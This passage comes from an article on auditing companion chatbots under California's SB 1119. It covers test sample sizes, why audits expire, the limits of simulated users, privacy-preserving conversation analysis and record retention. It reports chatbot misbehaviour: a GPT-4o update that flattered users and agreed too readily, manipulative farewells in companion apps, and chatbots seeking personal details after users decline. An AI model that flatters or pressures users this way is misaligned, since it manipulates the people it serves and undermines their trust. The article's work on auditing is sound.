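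Finding a fault takes fewer tests than showing that a company has reduced it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 2% to 1% in the share of conversations with the fault, at the usual level of statistical significance, an auditor would need about 2,300 conversations with each version of the chatbot.

The tests must also resemble real use. Running 149 nearly identical conversations about travel would reveal little about how a chatbot treats someone who has just been through a divorce. Apps like Character.AI are also harder to test because users create many of the characters. Testing six behaviours in ten characters, with 149 conversations for each combination, would take 8,940 conversations.

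### Why audits expire

A new system prompt can change a chatbot's behaviour without any change to the model, as it did in Zhan and colleagues' trial. An operator could pass an audit and, the same day, add an instruction to ask users for their phone numbers.

Changes can also go wrong by accident. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily, then withdrew it within days. The company later said that the update had done well on its standard tests, but that it had no specific test for this problem before release. Some testers had felt that something was slightly off.

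An operator should run a fixed set of tests after every change to the model, system prompt, memory or filters, and keep some of the tests secret so that nobody can train the chatbot to pass them. It should also run them when it hasn't changed anything, because if the app uses another company's model, that model may be updated without the operator noticing.

SB 1119 requires much less frequent outside audits. An operator needs a first independent audit by January 2029, or before launch if the chatbot launches later, and another every two years. It also needs one before releasing a major update if its own risk assessment shows an increased risk to children, but a small change to the prompt might not count as a major update.

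Under the law, the auditor examines the company's policies, controls and testing records, which could reveal decisions that test conversations would not. But the law doesn't require the auditor to talk to the chatbot. An operator must cite the public benchmarks it consulted and explain why if it relied on them alone. Another new law, the California Legislature's *AB 1405* (2026), deals with the registration of AI auditors.

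Until 2032, companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt from the audits. This probably exempts the makers of most dedicated companion apps, including the ones that produced the manipulative farewells. Large developers, which already publish some tests of their own, are the most likely to be audited.

Most readers will see only a summary of the audit on the company's website. The attorney general also receives a summary and can request the full report only "for cause". This protects trade secrets but makes it hard for other researchers to tell how many tests an auditor ran.

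### What simulated users miss

An auditor can use a language model to simulate a user and run 80 conversations in an afternoon, but the model doesn't become lonely between conversations as a person might. If the simulated user seems attached to the chatbot by the end, that is because of its instructions or the model's training. The auditor can instruct it to act like someone who has used the app for a year, but the test then reflects the auditor's idea of what attachment looks like.

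Some effects, such as the early signs of dependency in Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, appear only over time, so a transcript from the first day could not have shown them. A reply such as "I was hoping you'd come back" might also be harmless once but become a problem when someone hears it every night.

Simulated users can also be too talkative. Wang and colleagues' simulated users, for example, said too much about their symptoms. An audit with such users might overestimate how much personal information a chatbot extracts, or miss pressure that the chatbot applies only when a user is reluctant.

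A better audit would add a panel of volunteers who use the app for several months, answer regular questions about their reliance on it and donate some of their conversations. They would need a way to leave and someone to contact if they became distressed. Results from the panel would be slow, so the company might have changed the model before they arrived. Auditors could run quick simulated tests on each release and use the panel to look for effects that those tests can't detect.

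### Auditing conversations without reading them

Real conversations are the best evidence of how a chatbot treats people, but auditors who read them to protect users also see what those users wanted to keep private. For example, an auditor who opens the woman's message about her antidepressants learns that she has not told her husband about them.

Clio, a system that Anthropic described in December 2024, partly solves the problem of auditing chatbots without exposing users' conversations. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model labels each group. The system then drops groups that represent too few users. Analysts see the labels and totals instead of individual conversations.

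In June 2025 Anthropic used Clio to study about 4.5 million conversations with Claude. It found that 2.9% were emotional, such as requests for personal advice or company, and that Claude resisted what the user wanted in less than 10% of supportive conversations. A similar system could estimate how often a companion app asks for personal details after a user declines to give them, without showing anyone those details.

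Aggregate analysis can also miss problems. Dropping small groups protects people with unusual problems, but it could hide a fault that affects only a few dozen users. A summary might record that a user "discussed feeling lonely" and leave out the chatbot's sentence that made her stay. The company runs the analysis itself, so outsiders have to trust its instructions and its totals.

On a sealed server, the company can't read conversations. An auditor could still test the chatbot with invented users, and attestation could prove that the server runs the version the auditor tested. To learn about real conversations, the auditor would need either an approved program on the server that releases only totals, or users willing to donate their chats. Donation leaves the choice to users, but those most attached to a chatbot may be the least willing to report it.

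SB 1119 favours keeping evidence in one version of this conflict. If an operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot, or has warned a parent of an imminent risk, it must preserve the relevant records for at least three years and can't delete the child's account during that time. Those records could show a family or a court what the chatbot said, but they could also be the conversations that a surviving child most wants to erase.
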